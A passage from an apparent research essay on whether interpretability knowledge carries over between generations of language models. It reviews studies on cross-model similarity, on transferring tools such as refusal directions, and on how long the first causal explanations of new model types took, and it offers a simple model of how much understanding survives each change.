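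How often activation oracles identified a model's quirk also depended on how the model acquired it. They identified it 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, and 16.3% of the time in models of the same architecture that learned it by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Researchers comparing a dense model with a reasoning model could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of reinforcement learning.

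Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for similarities among 14 dense models and added two larger ones as a check. They gave the models 800 problems and compared activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. They split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

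Late layers therefore seem to differ greatly even among ordinary transformers, so a finding about a late layer might not transfer to another dense model either. The high similarity in early layers need not reflect anything the models learned, because in a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on this measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

Usama and Chang also removed single attention heads from six models. Removing the most influential head they found changed 20% of answers in two of the models and 63% in another. They used only 30 problems per model and did not measure recall, but the range suggests that ordinary variation between models could explain much of why OLMoE and the dense OLMo differ in how much they depend on their most important heads. Testing several models of each design, as Enouen and Galhotra did for position encoding, better separates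 the effect of a design from the peculiarities of one model.

Results also differ between mixture-of-experts models. Lu and colleagues could trace part of a fact to one expert in Qwen3 but not in Mixtral. They describe the two as separate case studies because the models have different tokenizers, training data and numbers of experts.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Some of the within-paradigm evidence is encouraging. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that some trained tools can move between models without being rebuilt. They used 11 dense chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. They then used the map to transfer a tool, such as the direction that makes a model refuse requests, and compared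 the result with the second model's own version.

Success depended on which prompts they had used to fit the map.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Effect on refusal | Gain on science questions | Gain on questions about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool handles | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Grade-school maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

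Each figure is the imported tool's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own tool. A negative figure means that the model chose worse answers with the imported tool than with no tool. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102%, and the prompts didn't have to be labeled for the second model. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked at full strength in one with 70 billion. Random directions had almost no effect on refusal.

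The mathematics explains why the prompts matter. Let $\delta$ be the tool, computed as the difference between average activations on two kinds of prompt, and let $X$ contain the first model's activations on the prompts used to fit the map, with their average subtracted. The share of the tool that these prompts cover is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \delta\, S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X,$$

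where $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the map's weights small. Along an independent direction in which the activations have a total squared variation of $\mu$, the matrix $S_\lambda$ multiplies the tool by $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $\mu = 99$ keeps 99% of its length, and one with $\mu = 0$ disappears. If the tool points equally along both, $\kappa$ is $0.99/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.70.

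This accounts for the low figure on science questions. The ordinary prompts included 600 questions from the same source, but without the candidate answers that the tool compares, so the map had no examples of the activations the tool uses. Across more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage went with better transfer.

Armstrong and colleagues' success is compatible with Usama and Chang's finding that late layers differ, because CKA compares activations as a whole, while a fitted map can pick out and stretch the few directions that two models share. Two models can also share a direction without both using it. Usama and Chang could predict correctness in one model with a classifier trained on another, though only slightly better than by always guessing the more common outcome, and removing the relevant information changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers.

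How much work a transfer saves also depends on the tool. Researchers can rebuild a refusal direction in a new model from the same prompts, so transferring the old one is more useful as evidence that the two models handle refusal similarly than as a way to save work. Transferring the tools for judging answers and sentiment saves more work, because rebuilding them requires labelled examples.

Armstrong and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts, hybrid or reasoning models. The maps that Zeng and colleagues fitted between Qwen and Granite suggest the approach could work across some designs. Researchers would probably have to include long chains of thought among the prompts to transfer a tool to a reasoning model. No choice of prompts would help if the new model computes something that has no counterpart in the old one.

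### How long did the first explanations take?

The premise that shifts arrive before researchers understand the current models well is partly about timing. One rough measure is the lag between the first widely used model of a kind and the first experiment that causally tested one of its mechanisms.

| Kind of model | Widely used example | Causal account of one mechanism | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language transformer | GPT-2, February 2019 | Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, March 2022 | 37 months |
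| Very long inputs | Claude with 100,000 tokens, May 2023 | Wu and colleagues on retrieval heads, April 2024 | 11 months |
| Image input | LLaVA 1.5, October 2023 | Neo and colleagues on object patches, October 2024 | 12 months |
| Mixture of experts | Mixtral, December 2023 | Lu and colleagues on factual recall, June 2026 | 30 months |
| Reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Bogdan and colleagues on important sentences, June 2025 | 5 months |
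| Hybrid | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Zeng and colleagues on retrieval, November 2026 | 9 months |

Most of the later lags are much shorter than the first, as one would expect if methods carry over. But many more people work on interpretability now, and the results that mark the end of each lag are not equally hard to achieve. The experiments on reasoning models, for example, identified influential sentences, which is a different kind of result from tracing a circuit. Any of the lags could also turn out to be shorter if an earlier study is found.

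Choosing the dates involves judgement. In 2025, IBM released the Granite hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied, so starting there would lengthen the hybrid lag. But Bick, Xing and Gu traced retrieval in hybrids to a few attention heads in 2025. If that counts as the first causal account, researchers explained part of the mechanism before Qwen3.5 existed, and the lag is negative. Zeng and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs is the first work to separate the roles of linear and ordinary attention in a retrieval circuit.

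None of these lines of research has reached maturity. Zeng and colleagues explained one artificial lookup task, and no single block controls it in their largest models. Lu and colleagues disrupted Qwen3's recall and then restored the expert's contribution. This made the right word more probable in 67% of cases but never made it the model's top prediction.

If maturity means being able to predict what a model will do on arbitrary inputs, researchers have not reached it for dense transformers either, more than four years after they tested induction heads in them. The premise about timing is therefore well supported, but the conclusion could be true without any resets. Researchers who still understand their most familiar models poorly would understand new ones poorly even if every result carried over. Barez and colleagues add that many methods scale badly as models grow, so understanding can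 fall further behind even when the design stays the same.

### A simple model of carry-over

A small calculation shows how much the share of knowledge that survives could matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose researchers would fully understand one kind of model after $T$ years of steady work, developers switch to a new kind every $S$ years, and a share $c$ of the current understanding survives each switch. If $U_n$ is the level of understanding just before switch $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

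$$U_{n+1} = c\,U_n + \frac{S}{T}, \qquad U^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{S/T}{1-c}\right).$$

The first equation adds the progress made between two switches to the progress that survived the last switch. The second gives the level where the peaks settle after many switches. With $T = 6$ and $S = 2$, the peaks develop as follows.

| Share carried over | First peak | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
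| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 60% | 81% | 98% | 100% |

In its strict form, the restart argument assumes $c = 0$, and researchers then never get more than a third of the way to full understanding, however many decades they work. If they keep half of their understanding at each switch, the long-run peak doubles, and if they keep two thirds or more, they can eventually reach full understanding. But these peaks occur just before a switch. With $c = 0.5$, understanding falls from 67% to 33% at each switch, just when developers start to use the new models.

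The speed of change matters as much as the share retained. If developers switched every year instead of every two years, researchers would peak at only 33% with half carried over, the same as with nothing carried over at the two-year pace. But if better methods cut $T$ from six years to three, researchers would reach 67% at the two-year pace even with nothing carried over.

The model is based on steady progress, but progress so far looks uneven. Researchers twice revised their explanation of tiny networks trained on group operations, although nobody had changed how those networks were built. Knowledge can shrink between shifts when an accepted explanation turns out to be wrong. It can also grow faster than the model allows if one good idea explains many things at once, or if AI systems take over much of the work.

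It also treats understanding as a single measurable stock. In the table of cases, methods survived much better than particular findings, so no single value of $c$ describes both. Suppose that 90% of methods survive each switch but only 20% of findings, with $T$ and $S$ as before. Methods would eventually reach 100%, while findings would never exceed 42%. An average of the two would hide the limit on findings, which is what matters to someone who wants to monitor a particular model. Methods may also belong in $T$ instead of $c$, because they mainly speed up new findings.

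How often changes happen may also depend on how radical they are. Small changes to a design are easier to make, so developers may make them often, but they probably leave most knowledge intact. Radical changes may be rare and destroy far more. The restart argument is most worrying if changes are both frequent and radical, but so far they have mostly been frequent and partial.

Finally, in the model, each shift finishes before the next begins, but developers combine them. Granite 4.0-7B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both have recurrent layers as well as experts. If each change alone preserved 80% of what researchers know, and the losses were independent, the two together would preserve 64%. The combined loss could be larger, because a patch to the recurrent state may also change which experts the network uses, and researchers would have to control for both effects. It could also be smaller, because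 some work is needed only once per new model, such as refitting SAEs, whether developers changed one thing or two.
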